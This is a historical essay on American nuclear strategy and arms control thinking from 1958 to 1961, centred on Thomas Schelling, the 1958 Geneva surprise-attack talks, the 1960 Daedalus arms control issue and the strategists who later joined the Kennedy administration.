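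Some of Schelling's conclusions were uncomfortable. Weapons that could kill only civilians were defensive in the sense that they gave their owner no reason to strike first, while accurate weapons aimed at the enemy's missiles endangered both sides. He thought Americans should welcome hard-to-find missile submarines in the Soviet navy as well as their own. The US Navy had to keep looking for ways to detect them, in case the Soviet Union found one first, but Americans should hope the search failed. Schelling compared this mutual vulnerability to an exchange of hostages, except that each side's population stayed at home.

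So the agreements he had in mind were modest. Each side might give up exposed weapons that were useful mainly for a first strike, or keep missiles far enough apart to reduce their accuracy. The two sides might also adopt traffic rules for flights near the North Pole. His 1960 essay *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* described such measures as military cooperation with potential enemies.

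Schelling also wanted a government to be able to prove in a crisis that it wasn't attacking. A government trying to prove this wants inspectors to succeed, unlike one hiding an attack. Schelling thought that if the two powers ever stationed inspectors to monitor a nuclear test ban, they should give them more mobility and better communications than that job required, so that the inspectors could also help in an emergency. The hot line that the two governments set up in 1963 met part of this need.

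### The Geneva conference of 1958

The two sides had already tried to negotiate about surprise attack. Experts from five Western countries met experts from the Soviet Union and its allies in Geneva on 10 November 1958. The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1958–1960* lists William C. Foster as the American representative. The Harvard Crimson's *Kistiakowsky Is Named American Science Delegate* (1958) reported that George Kistiakowsky, a Harvard chemist on Eisenhower's Science Advisory Committee, would be one of three US representatives. Jerome Wiesner was a member of the delegation, and Wohlstetter advised it.

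Officials in Washington had spent much of the autumn arguing over what the delegation could discuss. Late in September a White House aide, Minshull, described the choice in *Memorandum From Minshull to Killian* (1958). The Americans could discuss inspection alone, or they could also consider limits on the readiness, location and size of forces. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, opposed discussing limits because he thought it would let the Soviet Union bring back old proposals such as "ban the bomb." Foster wanted at least to examine how well safeguards would work at different levels of armament. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records both men's arguments.

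At the same meeting James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, said every technical analysis he had seen found little value in more inspection where missiles were concerned. He cited the Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack (1958), which had reported in August. The delegation still went to Geneva with instructions not to discuss limits.

The Western side presented papers on the value of inspection and observation, including one on missiles. The Soviet side proposed inspection in a zone reaching 800 kilometers on either side of the line dividing Europe. The zone would have covered West Germany and most of Poland but very little Soviet territory and no American territory. Soviet experts argued that a country planning a major surprise attack would first have to concentrate its ground forces. Two generals who advised Dulles suspected this was a way to avoid missile inspections, according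 to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among John Foster Dulles, Department of State Officials*.

The talks broke off in December without agreement. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III*, which dates the formal suspension to 21 January 1959, notes that the Soviet Union resisted inspection of its military sites and would not confine the discussion to inspection. The American delegation had little authority to discuss anything else. Soviet secrecy also had a military purpose. Foster told Dulles afterward that keeping missile bases secret was equivalent to hardening them against attack. By Schelling's reasoning, the United States was asking the Soviet Union to expose the few missiles it had, which might have made both sides less safe.

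Kistiakowsky came to a similar view about American forces. While the delegation was presenting papers in favor of inspection, he was privately growing more worried about it. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*, he told Eisenhower that inspectors would learn where American forces were, how ready they were and how well protected. If the system then failed to give warning, the Soviet Union would have gained a great advantage. He and other delegates now thought inspection was useful only alongside limits on arms, such as a maximum number of missiles or submarines on patrol. Inspectors would have plenty of time to check that a force was within its limit, whereas a warning of attack had to arrive almost instantly.

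Schelling shared the worry about exposing forces. He recalled that high winds had once grounded a very large part of the B-36 fleet. An enemy whose inspectors could report such an event the same day was much more dangerous than one who knew only that such things happened. He also thought inspection would be easier if the two sides restricted where forces could go. But he would have asked how low Kistiakowsky's limits were, since a low limit on missiles could make a surprise attack easier.

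The American participants had also discovered how badly prepared they were. Kistiakowsky thought the Soviet Union had kept a strong group working on disarmament since the Second World War, and when the Americans made a proposal, the Soviet experts saw its weak points at once. The American missile experts sent Wiesner a list of problems in a December memorandum, which appears in the CIA's *Participation in Geneva Surprise Attack Discussions* (1959). They had never settled whether inspectors' messages could arrive quickly enough to warn of a missile attack. American intelligence could not tell them whether Soviet missiles would be mobile or fixed. The Western missile group first met on 25 November, two weeks into the conference, and none of the allied members had worked directly on missiles. The Americans took technical details from the magazine *Aviation Week* to avoid revealing secrets to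 their allies.

Killian proposed permanent study groups under a standing committee of senior officials, and Eisenhower agreed. Kistiakowsky wanted a military task force to test inspection methods in field exercises, because so far everyone had worked only on paper. Foster reported that the participants agreed it would be useless to resume talks on the same narrow technical basis.

### Objections to the game theory

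Schelling assumed rational behavior in his theory, although leaders in a crisis may be tired, angry or misinformed. He said he did so because the assumption was productive for building theory, and he did not claim that it was the one closest to the truth. The results might be a good approximation of real behavior or a caricature of it, and people would have to use judgment in applying them. He did not think governments were very rational in practice. Elsewhere in the book he argued that a decision in a crisis might depend on who happened to be present and which studies were finished, and his models of surprise attack included a chance of irrational attack.

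The assumption that both governments know the probability of an enemy attack is harder to defend. American officials badly overestimated the Soviet missile force in 1960, and intentions are harder to estimate than missile numbers. A government that puts the enemy's probability of attacking at 0.6 when it is really 0.1 may start a war that Schelling's first model would have ruled out.

The payoffs are also invented, which Schelling intended only as an example. His main result, that making surprise less profitable raises the threshold, holds for any *h*. But how worried anyone should have been in 1958 depends heavily on the payoffs. Schelling noted that *h* would be a small fraction if the winner's victory was Pyrrhic. If *h* is 0.05, the threshold is 0.95, and only near-certainty of attack would justify striking first. Eisenhower seems to have seen nuclear war this way. After Geneva he said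 that a Soviet missile attack would destroy much of the United States but would bring so much retaliation that it made no sense as a way to wage war. If he was right, false alarms were probably a greater danger than deliberate preemption.

The models leave out what the two governments were quarreling about. Schelling replied that almost no international conflict is pure opposition, because even bitter enemies would both lose from some outcomes. Enemies therefore have a common interest, but their governments may not be able to act on it in the middle of a dispute. Foster came back from Geneva convinced that the Soviet Union was deeply afraid of a reunified Germany. When he suggested broader talks, Robert Lovett, a former secretary of defense, doubted that talks could resume while Berlin and Germany were in crisis.

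Schelling gave more space to a related problem, the protection of American allies. The United States protected them by threatening nuclear retaliation, but carrying out that threat could be suicidal if Soviet forces could survive an American first strike. Making those forces secure might therefore leave Western Europe less safe. Schelling answered that a threat of limited retaliation would then become more believable, because neither side would be so quick to mistake a small attack for the start of an all-out one. This is only a partial answer, since he admitted that a war of limited reprisals might be at least as hard to control as a local war.

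In a 1980 preface, Schelling said he had been wrong to hope that game theorists would turn to practical problems of this kind. He recalled a journal editor who made him remove some small payoff tables because they might intimidate readers. The response to the book that pleased him most came from John Strachey, a former Marxist economist and British defense minister who was writing a book on disarmament. Strachey told him how much the book had helped his thinking. Schelling assumed one of his more sophisticated ideas was responsible, but it was the simple point that two enemies could have common interests as part of the conflict itself.

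## What did the arms control meetings and publications of 1960 and 1961 add?

By 1960 Schelling had published on surprise attack and Wohlstetter on vulnerable bombers, but little had been published on arms control itself. Jerome Wiesner complained of this in his foreword to *Arms Control* (1960), a special issue of *Daedalus*, the quarterly journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The lack of published material had badly handicapped the discussion groups and seminars on the subject that had been meeting around Boston for two years. Wiesner put the shortage down to how few people had done the work, not to secrecy. Newspaper columns and even the *Congressional Record* carried plenty of secret military information, while the classified literature had little of substance about limiting arms.

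The meetings and publications of 1960 and 1961 extended Schelling's earlier argument that enemies could cooperate against surprise attack. By 1961 he and his colleagues were claiming more broadly that arms control was part of military policy in general and that governments could practice much of it without signing anything. The Cambridge group and its guests did much of this work within about a year. They published twenty essays in Daedalus and held a summer study, and Schelling and Halperin turned the discussions into a short book.

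### How the Daedalus issue came about

Gerald Holton, a Harvard physicist, edited the journal Daedalus. Early in 1960 or shortly before, the MIT physicist Victor Weisskopf showed him a draft article by Leo Szilard, who had first thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Daedalus was a quarterly, too slow for the article, so Holton decided to devote a whole issue to arms control. Holton (1960) told Szilard in a letter of 25 May that his essay had "triggered the chain of events" behind the issue. Szilard had remarked on television the previous Sunday that the field had no source book, and Holton hoped to supply one.

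Holton's published note in Daedalus does not mention Szilard. Holton wrote there that professional discussion had become good and plentiful enough to fill such an issue only late in 1959, as if the field were a reactor that had passed "beyond critical." The two explanations are compatible, since Szilard's draft gave Holton the idea, and Holton could not have found the authors a year earlier.

Wiesner chaired a guest editorial board mostly from Harvard and MIT, including Robert Bowie, Bernard Feld and Henry Kissinger. Donald Brennan became guest editor and drew up the table of contents. The Johnson Foundation of Racine, Wisconsin, funded the project. On 20 and 21 May 1960, days after the Paris summit between Eisenhower and Khrushchev collapsed, most of the authors met some forty other specialists in a closed conference at the Academy's house, where everyone had received the drafts beforehand.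 Wohlstetter and Rowen came from RAND, and the other guests included Paul Nitze, a former head of policy planning at the State Department, and Harold Brown, a physicist who worked on nuclear weapons. Participants continued the argument by mail, and several authors substantially rewrote their essays. Brennan thanked Brown and Herbert Dinerstein, a RAND specialist on Soviet strategy, for improving his discussion of whether Moscow was planning a war.

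Holton had asked only Americans to write because any treaty would have to satisfy the president's advisers and the Senate. He admitted that a different choice would have sharpened the disagreements. The draft contents list he sent Szilard included a section of brief foreign comments, for which he hoped to ask Bertrand Russell, the UN secretary-general Dag Hammarskjöld and several Soviet figures, among others. He postponed that section to the following issue. Wiesner noted that nearly all the contributors had worked closely with the government in the past decade. So the issue shows the views of people near American policy, along with those of a few outsiders whom they considered worth answering.

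The issue was out by late September, and Brennan edited a book version, *Arms Control, Disarmament, and National Security*, in 1961. Kennedy later called the issue the "Bible" on the subject, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' short account of the project, *Arms Control, Disarmament and National Security*. The Academy doesn't say when or to whom he said this, so the remark is weak evidence that he had read it.

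### Brennan, Kahn, Teller and Fromm

Brennan opened the Daedalus issue by defining arms control broadly, as a cooperative approach to armament policy that covered how governments developed, deployed and used weapons as well as how many they had. It could include disarmament, but also building more weapons of certain kinds. The cooperation did not have to be explicit. Brennan counted the new treaty on Antarctica, the unarmed border between the United States and Canada, and the absence of gas warfare in the Second World War as arms control. He conceded that many specialists would have kept the term for explicit agreements.

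Brennan proposed to judge each measure by weighing the dangers it removed against the dangers it created. A government might hide forbidden weapons, or use inspectors to prepare a surprise attack. He also worried that inspection could cause irritation. It was "institutionalized distrust," and people might resent the inspectors or quarrel about who should pay for them. He suggested giving inspectors something useful to do for their hosts. A network that listened for bomb tests could also collect geophysical data, and inspectors at nuclear plants could check radiation levels for the health authorities. He wasn't sure that either idea was feasible.

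Brennan thought the evidence was overwhelming that the Soviet Union was not planning to start a nuclear war. The Soviet government constantly told its people that it wanted peace, and it had held no drills to evacuate its largest cities, which foreign tourists would almost certainly have noticed. If he was wrong, he saw no point in negotiating, because a government set on war would sign an agreement only to choose a better moment to attack. In that case, he thought the United States should double or triple its defense budget.

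Herman Kahn, the RAND physicist, approached the subject through an imaginary weapon, the Doomsday Machine. It would be a computer wired to a device that could destroy all human life, and it would set the device off automatically if the enemy broke certain rules. Kahn wrote that a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, resistant to accidents and controllable. The machine would probably beat any real weapon on the first five qualities, but it would fail completely on control, because a single mistake or disputed rule would kill everyone. He had described the device in briefings for two years, and nearly all the senior officers and officials rejected it. Some scientists and engineers did not, which he found disquieting.

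Kahn wanted to show that nobody really wants to maximize deterrence alone, because people also care what happens if it fails. He thought that the United States and NATO would reluctantly accept a defense that might kill one or two hundred million people if it failed, but would refuse one that put one or two billion at risk, even if it was less likely to fail. In a hypothetical example, a system with a 2 percent chance of a failure that kills 100 million people has an expected toll of 2 million deaths. A second system that is half as likely to fail, but kills a billion people when it does, has an expected toll of 10 million.

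Edward Teller, who had helped to invent the hydrogen bomb, doubted that arms control would bring peace. He blamed the Second World War on a "race for disarmament" among the peaceful countries. Most of his essay in Daedalus was about a nuclear test ban, which he thought the Soviet Union could secretly break. A bomb set off in a large underground cavity would shake the ground about 300 times less than usual. Monitoring muffled explosions of more than 20 kilotons would take 600 seismic stations in the Soviet Union alone and probably many inspections a day. He thought smaller ones were practically impossible to detect.

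The dispute over inspection depended on the probability of detecting a secret test, and fairly small differences in that probability matter a great deal. If each secret test has a 20 percent chance of discovery, a government that carries out ten of them has an 89 percent chance of getting caught at least once. If the chance per test is 1 percent, the chance of getting caught falls below 10 percent. Teller thought the true chance was close to zero for underground tests. He had an interest in the answer because he wanted to continue testing, but nobody had refuted his technical point in 1960. In a note to his own essay, William Fox of Columbia University quoted George Kistiakowsky, who had written that scientists can say how much a monitoring system will detect, but whether that is adequate for national security is a political and military question.

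Teller also used the strategists' reasoning against the ban. He agreed that the United States needed a force that could retaliate after an attack and therefore did not need a "nervous trigger finger." He argued that more tests would produce lighter warheads, which would fit on smaller and more mobile missiles and make a second-strike force cost a fraction as much. Schelling admitted in the same issue that further tests might either help protect retaliatory weapons or improve the weapons that threatened them, and that there had been almost no public discussion of which was more likely.

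Erich Fromm, a psychoanalyst, took the position furthest from Teller's. He argued for complete unilateral disarmament, although he thought neither government would accept it soon. As a more practical policy, he drew on the psychologist Charles Osgood and proposed that the United States take smaller steps that clearly reduced its threat to the Soviet Union, such as stopping tests or closing a base. It should announce each step in advance and say what it hoped for in return, without demanding a promise. Each step had to put the United States at some military disadvantage, but not a crippling one.

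Fromm quoted Kahn's remark that the main thing the two countries had to fear from each other was "fear itself," and concluded that if either disarmed, war would become unlikely. By Schelling's theory, he was half right. If the United States had no weapons, the Soviet Union would have no reason to strike in self-defense. But it could also strike without facing retaliation, so whether it attacked would depend on whether it had some other motive. Fromm saw this and spent several pages on Soviet motives. He described the Soviet Union as one of the most conservative, class-ridden societies in the world, with no economic need for conquest and no wish to govern rebellious French and American workers. He accused supporters of deterrence of planning for whatever was possible and ignoring what was probable, which he compared to paranoia.

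Brennan agreed with much of this account of Soviet intentions, but he thought Soviet leaders were "intensely and skillfully opportunistic" and might exploit a careless agreement even if they had signed it honestly. He also thought a government had to prepare for some unpleasant but unlikely possibilities, since its rivals' plans could change in response to its own. Fromm's psychiatric comparison doesn't deal with that, because an enemy's attack may become more plausible when a government stops guarding against it, while a patient's delusions do not.

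### Restraint without trust

Schelling's essay appeared in Holton's draft list as "Limited Arms Control Measures" and in print as "Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization." The second title describes the essay better, because its subject was what each side might do provided the other did something similar.

Schelling began by attacking two common beliefs, the first being that disarmament saves money. He complained that officials still talked this way "without noticing that under the new philosophy it could cost more." To make a first strike less attractive, a government may have to buy better-protected missiles, more submarines, and communications that still work after an attack. Brennan also thought arms control could cost more, because he expected inspection to cost more than any modest cut in weapons would save. Neither man thought this was an argument against arms control, since a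 country that pays for armies to make itself safer can pay for inspectors for the same reason.

Schelling rejected the other belief, that enemies have to trust each other before they can agree. He thought common interests were enough, unless the Soviet Union had already decided to attack. Both governments wanted to reduce the dangers of surprise attack and false alarms, and to keep third countries from drawing them into a war. He suspected that having to pretend to trust each other would make it harder for them to see these interests clearly. Ancient rulers who hated each other had exchanged hostages, drunk from the same glass and met in public to deter murder. They did not need good faith, because each could see what the other stood to lose.

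Schelling suggested looking for worthwhile measures by asking which inventions both sides wished had turned out differently. If both wished that radar had a longer range, each could let the other build a radar post on its territory. If both wanted to be unsure whether their missiles could destroy the other's underground silos, they could ban tests of large weapons before either had a finished silo to test them against. If both wanted to hide missiles on railroad cars, they could agree not to use certain methods of surveillance. Some of these wishes conflict. More tests might also help a country defend its missile sites, in which case a ban would be a mistake.

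Much of the essay is about why this would be difficult. Experts would disagree about whether a given measure was stabilizing, and the answer might change before the diplomats finished. A reconnaissance satellite that gave both sides reassuring warning one year might help an attacker find targets the next. A narrowly defined measure was also more likely to favor one side. Schelling thought larger packages would help, because the biases would tend to cancel out. Suppose one measure leaves the United States better off by 6 and the Soviet Union worse off by 2, and another does the reverse. The losing side would reject either measure on its own, but together they leave each side better off by 4. Wiesner, who wrote the essay on comprehensive systems, wanted agreements that covered many weapons at once, and this canceling of biases is one of the better reasons for them.

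Schelling was more interested in restraint that needed no agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union had both stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, and by 1960 they still had no test ban treaty. He thought public opinion could not fully explain the pause. Each government probably also expected the other to resume testing if it did, and Schelling pointed out that the same expectation would be the main thing enforcing a signed treaty. He thought there were other examples. American bombers on patrol stayed behind certain lines that Soviet radar could presumably observe. Neither side jammed the other's military communications. In limited wars, both sides paid attention to seemingly legalistic distinctions, such as whether a great power was supplying an ally with weapons or with soldiers.

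He concluded from these cases that countries that cannot discuss a limit openly are more likely to keep to it if it is simple and conspicuous, such as "no nuclear weapons", a river or a parallel of latitude. A limit such as "no weapons above a certain yield, except against certain targets" is too complicated. For the same reason, a complete halt to testing would probably last longer than a selective one, even if the selective one were fairer.

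Schelling's examples are weaker evidence than he made them seem. A government may leave enemy radios alone because it wants to listen to them, or because it has never thought of jamming them. From outside, this looks the same as restraint that depends on the other side's restraint. The test moratorium is the best example because the two governments were clearly watching each other, and it went much as he described. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, after nearly three years, the United States followed within weeks. The moratorium had not protected either side if the other changed its mind.

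Tacit restraint also requires each side to understand what the other is doing. If Washington sharply raised its defense budget to protect its missiles and slow down its reactions in a crisis, Soviet analysts might see only the increase. Schelling therefore thought officials should explain their reasoning consistently at home, where Soviet officials would also hear it. If diplomats still had to make disarmament speeches they did not believe, he suggested that they make the insincerity obvious so that the Russians would look elsewhere for the real message. He had little confidence that the Pentagon, the State Department and Congress could send such a clear signal, but he thought it worth trying.

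Schelling also wanted the two sides to exchange some information about their forces. Suppose each feels safe as long as the enemy has no more than twice as many missiles. If both know the numbers, both can stop at a low level. A government that has to guess will build against the highest plausible figure, which will alarm the other side. Schelling noted that it was mostly the Americans who lacked this information, and that Moscow might benefit from providing it, because an exaggerated missile gap could provoke an American crash program. Khrushchev's boasts were misleading the Americans further, but telling the truth would have lost him a useful bluff and perhaps revealed where his missiles were.

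### A proposal for a crisis

One of Schelling's proposals developed his idea that test-ban inspectors could also help in an emergency. Soviet observers would live near important sites in the United States, with their own communications to Moscow, and American observers would do the same in the Soviet Union.

Kahn's essay explains what they would be for. He thought a nuclear war was most likely to start by accident. He expected commanders who saw a false alarm, such as a flock of geese on a radar screen, to wait for confirmation before attacking, but he worried about what they would do while they waited. An ambiguous signal might lead the Air Force to put its bombers in the air as a precaution. Soviet radar would detect them, and Moscow would prepare its own forces as a precaution. American officers would see those preparations and take them as confirmation of the original signal. Although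 both sides had acted defensively, each would now have stronger evidence that the other was attacking. The Soviet delegate Arkady Sobolev had described a similar sequence to the UN Security Council in April 1958.

With observers in place, Washington could interrupt this by taking them to a bomber base or a missile site within a few hours and letting them report what they saw, in a way that Moscow would believe. But there would be no time in a crisis to choose the observers, train them and fly them in, so nearly everything would have to be ready beforehand. The governments would need to know who should call whom and to have thought about what evidence would persuade the other side. Schelling considered the latter an intellectual job that someone could start at once.

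The plan has obvious limits. A few observers cannot see submarines, and a government preparing an attack could show them a quiet base. Observers stationed permanently near bases would also learn about those bases, which had worried Kistiakowsky at Geneva. And Kahn's sequence might take minutes rather than hours. Schelling claimed only that such people "might be useful someday," which seems right. They would cost little, and would help most in a slow crisis in which both governments wanted to calm down but neither could prove it.

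### The summer study and *Strategy and Arms Control*

The discussions continued in Cambridge that summer. In *Endless Summer* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012), the historian Michael Krepon lists Brennan, Schelling, Halperin, Wiesner, Feld, Rowen, Weisskopf and the physicist Hans Bethe among the participants in a summer study on arms control, and traces both Brennan's book and Schelling and Halperin's to the study. This can be only partly true of Brennan's book, because Holton had most of the Daedalus essays by 25 May. During the academic year, a joint Harvard–MIT faculty seminar on arms control brought many of the same people together.

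The Academy printed the summer's notes and short papers in a cheap volume that few people have seen, and Krepon reproduces some of them. In one exchange, Schelling remarked that an arms race might be unlimited if each side was building a force to strike first, but might level off if each was building a force to retaliate. His earlier example, in which each missile has an even chance of hitting its target, shows why. If both sides have 200 missiles and want 100 to survive an attack, both can stop building. But if each wants to be able to leave the other with fewer than ten, it needs 1,000 missiles against the other's 200. The other side then needs 7,000 against those 1,000, and there is no number at which both can stop.

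Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, compared tacit restraint to common law. He said rules against disorderly conduct work better because they are vague. A country that consistently behaves in a certain way can create a norm without stating it, and if others follow, the norm becomes custom. This fits Schelling's idea of restraint without treaties but not his advice to set simple, conspicuous limits. Fisher was probably thinking of habits that form over years, where some ambiguity lets governments overlook small offenses. In a war, when each side is watching for the first sign that a limit has failed, Schelling's advice seems safer.

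The study's most lasting product was *Strategy and Arms Control* (Schelling and Halperin, 1961), which drew on the summer's discussions. Halperin, the study's youngest well-known member, was in his early twenties. He thought the field needed an introduction to the whole subject, because the existing essays each dealt with a part. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019), he kept pressing Schelling until Schelling agreed to write it with him. Brennan assisted them, and the Twentieth Century Fund, a research foundation in New York, published the book.

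Schelling and Halperin used "arms control" in the broad sense already described, to mean military cooperation between potential enemies. Its three aims were to avoid a war neither side wanted, reduce the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limit the violence if war came, for example by not attacking cities.

Kahn had listed three similar purposes in Daedalus. Two concerned the probability of war and one its damage, but he left out cost. The third of Schelling and Halperin's aims probably most surprised readers who had come to the subject through disarmament. Schelling had pointed out in his essay that even surrender might be impossible in a nuclear war, because the losing side would have no quick way to prove that it had given up its weapons. If it surrendered on conditions, it might need to keep a few missiles to make the winner honor them. Ending such a war would therefore require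 hurried and very demanding arms control, and he wanted governments to plan for it.

The aims can conflict. Sheltered missiles make war less likely but cost more. Kahn's Doomsday Machine would do better than any rival on the first aim and worse on the third. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of weapons that threaten cities, which Schelling preferred to weapons that threaten missiles. People who agreed on all three aims could still disagree about almost any weapon, because a definition cannot settle how much of one aim to give up for another.

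Schelling and Halperin suggested no final goal for arms control, and they thought a government could pursue it through treaties, tacit understandings or its own initiatives. They thought it should have substantially the same aims as military strategy, and they expected people to resist this idea. "Military collaboration with potential enemies is not a concept that comes naturally," they wrote. *The Future of Arms Control*, a 1961 article in *Operations Research*, similarly describes arms control as an extension of traditional strategy, and concedes that people still only dimly understood this relation to potential enemies.

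Schelling had made his main argument about cheating before the book appeared. He pointed out that a few hidden missiles matter more under a low limit than a high one, so an inspection system good enough for a modest agreement could be far too weak for an ambitious one. Governments would therefore need much better inspection as their forces shrank. This challenged the common expectation that small agreements would build the confidence for large ones, though it does not rule that out.

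Hedley Bull, an Australian who taught international relations in London, published *The Control of the Arms Race* the same year. He too defined arms control as military cooperation between antagonists, but he said explicitly that such cooperation might serve only the interests of the states involved or might serve interests that others shared. This distinction is easier to overlook from inside a superpower, but two superpowers can make their own relations safer in ways that suit nobody else. Kahn had mentioned an extreme possibility in a note to his Daedalus essay, in which the Soviet Union and the United States would combine and in effect govern the world.

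A version of *Strategy and Arms Control* is dated 5 February 1961, sixteen days after Kennedy took office. By then, some of the people who had argued over these ideas in Cambridge were already moving to Washington.

### Did arms control make the arms race respectable?

People who wanted disarmament had reason to dislike arms control. For years they had argued that nuclear arsenals endangered everyone, and now a group of well-connected professors was saying that governments could keep the arsenals, and perhaps enlarge them, as long as they arranged them properly. Arms control also offered officials a way to appear to be working for peace without giving anything up.

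Fromm's essay makes the moral part of the objection. He praised people who refused to make "millions of women and children and noncombatants hostages" for their governments' behavior, a phrase he took from the diplomat George Kennan. Schelling had used the same hostage comparison approvingly. Fromm also thought deterrence did harm even when it worked, because people who lived for years under the threat of mass killing, and who planned to inflict it on others, would become callous and give the state more and more power over them.

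Schelling and his colleagues did not really answer this. Schelling called stabilized deterrence "a poor second best" to a peaceful, disarmed world, but he compared it with nuclear war, which is fair only if disarmament is out of reach. Kahn felt the moral difficulty more than his reputation suggests. He wrote that American policy was close to becoming a "Suicide Pact," in which neither country protected its people and each relied on the other's ability to kill them. He found it dangerous that this no longer struck some people as bizarre. His remedy included civil defense, which Fromm would have disliked at least as much.

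The arms control strategists had a stronger answer to the claim that only disarmament could bring lasting peace. Schelling accused disarmament's supporters of a double standard, because they said people could not live with weapons without using them, yet assumed the same people could give up all their weapons and never rebuild them. Governments wise enough to stay disarmed, he argued, might also be wise enough to keep weapons without using them. A disarmed world would also still contain people who knew how to make bombs. Schelling and Halperin wrote that man's capacity for self-destruction could not be eradicated because "he knows too much!" In a crisis, countries would race to rearm, and a lead of a few weapons could be decisive.

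Brennan added that abolishing war would require either a change in outlook that nobody knew how to bring about or international machinery that could settle every serious conflict, including those between Israel and its neighbors and between France and the Algerian rebels. Either would take a long time at best. He thought governments would have done something profoundly useful if they could avoid nuclear war in the meantime.

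The time might not be long enough. Fromm cited a National Planning Association report warning that even a small danger of war adds up to a certainty if it continues long enough. If the chance of nuclear war is 1 percent a year, there is about a 40 percent chance of at least one in fifty years. Kahn, who agreed with Fromm about little else, compared a world with many nuclear powers to a ball balanced on a small cup. The ball could survive any ordinary disturbance, but sooner or later an extraordinary one would knock it off.

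The same arithmetic supports the arms controllers. If better-protected forces and fewer false alarms cut the yearly chance to 0.1 percent, the chance over fifty years falls to about 5 percent. No one in 1960 knew the true figure or how much any measure would reduce it. But a government that preferred disarmament would still want to lower the chance while it negotiated, and could use most of Schelling's measures to do so. Arms control conflicted with disarmament when a measure made later arms cuts harder, as building a large new force of well-protected missiles might.

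## Who entered the Kennedy administration, who stayed outside, and how did each gain a hearing?

Of the eleven strategists and scientists introduced at the start, only Hitch, Enthoven, Rowen and Wiesner worked full time in the Kennedy administration. Several of the others advised it from outside. Some of the most important jobs went to men who had sat in on the Cambridge discussions but were not known for writing about arms control, such as McGeorge Bundy, the Harvard dean who became Kennedy's national security adviser.

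ISA, in the table, is the Pentagon's Office of International Security Affairs, which handled the politics of defense policy.

| Person | Position in 1960 | Role in 1961–1963 | Route in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles Hitch | Head of economics at RAND | Comptroller of the Defense Department | McNamara's search for analysts |
| Alain Enthoven | RAND, then the Pentagon | Deputy comptroller for systems analysis | Already in the Pentagon; Hitch's former colleague |
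| Henry Rowen | RAND economist | Deputy assistant secretary of defense in ISA | RAND work and the Cambridge seminar |
| William Kaufmann | RAND political scientist | Consultant to the secretary of defense's office | RAND work |
| Paul Nitze | Research center at Johns Hopkins in Washington | Assistant secretary of defense, head of ISA | Campaign support and a transition report |
| John McNaughton | Harvard law professor | Arms control deputy in ISA, then general counsel | Uncertain, possibly Schelling |
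| Jerome Wiesner | MIT laboratory director | President's science adviser | Eisenhower's Science Advisory Committee |
| McGeorge Bundy | Harvard dean | National security adviser | Kennedy's choice after Nitze declined |
| Carl Kaysen | Harvard economist | Bundy's deputy | Harvard ties to Bundy |
| Walt Rostow | MIT economic historian | Bundy's deputy, then head of policy planning at the State Department | Campaign advice and the Cambridge seminar |
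| Abram Chayes | Harvard law professor | Legal adviser to the State Department | Campaign work and the Cambridge seminar |

Kaufmann is the only consultant in the table. The others held full-time posts, with regular duties and a place in the chain of command.

The Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior* (Cornell University Press) describes Rostow as the new head of policy planning in 1961, but the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961–1963* shows another man in that job until 3 December. Time reported in 1962 that Enthoven had taken leave from RAND two years earlier to work at the Pentagon, so he joined the Defense Department under Eisenhower and was promoted under McNamara.

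### Schelling, Wohlstetter and Halperin

Schelling, one of the best-known strategists, never took a full-time post under Kennedy, though he had offers. The clearest evidence comes from 1967, when Nicholas Katzenbach, the under secretary of state, wanted someone to work out how foreign aid, military assistance and other overseas programs could serve common aims in each country. The many people he asked inside and outside the government all suggested either Hitch or Schelling. In *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson*, Rostow called Schelling "just about the best man I could conceive of for this."

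According to Katzenbach's attached memo, Schelling was already serving on an Air Force science board and on the State Department's panel of advisers on Europe, had held various advisory positions at the Pentagon, and had advised the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), which Congress created in September 1961. Katzenbach understood that McNamara had "tried to lure him to Washington several times, without success." Johnson approved an offer, but Schelling remained a Harvard professor.

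According to a widely repeated story, Schelling declined the arms control job in ISA and recommended McNaughton for it. The story is plausible but still needs a firsthand source. McNaughton needed an introduction to the subject, since he was a lawyer who had written for a 1958 issue of Daedalus on evidence and inference but was not among the people named in its arms control issue. McNamara's repeated attempts to hire Schelling also fit the story. But Katzenbach's memo does not mention the recommendation, and the official list of posts includes only McNaughton's later appointment as general counsel, in July 1962.

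Wohlstetter did not move to the Pentagon either. *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962* (Hounshell, 1997) cites a memo he wrote to RAND's management committee in February 1960 about its program of broad policy studies. He stayed at RAND when Rowen, who had worked with him on the bomber bases, joined ISA, the Pentagon office that dealt with nuclear policy and the allies. Wohlstetter therefore had a close colleague in that office but no authority there himself.

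Halperin, who co-wrote *Strategy and Arms Control*, was a consultant to the secretary of defense's office under Kennedy and joined the Pentagon's staff years later. He described his career in a discussion among former officials, the transcript of which Daalder and Destler published in *Arms Control Policy and the National Security Council* (2001). As a consultant he did some work on arms control, including the test ban. According to the biographical note, he became a deputy assistant secretary in 1966. He dated that job to 1967 but mentioned holding other positions in the office first, which may explain the difference.

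### Campaign work and transition reports

Nitze's appointment shows that a traditional political career still counted for a lot. He had been head of policy planning under Truman and had helped write the Gaither report. In the 1960 primaries he first supported Senator Hubert Humphrey. His donation paid the salary of Humphrey's chief foreign policy adviser, Ernest Lefever, who attended the Daedalus conference that May. When Humphrey withdrew, Nitze switched to Kennedy.

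On 9 November, the day after the election, he handed in "Basic Strategic Judgments," a report he had written with others at Kennedy's request. He took the part on nuclear weapons from a talk he had given in California that year. The report left open whether the United States should seek the ability to win a nuclear war or only deny that ability to the Soviet Union. It also proposed a senior official for nuclear matters who would report to the president through the secretary of state. William Foster, who had led the American delegation at Geneva in 1958, took a similar job as ACDA's first director.

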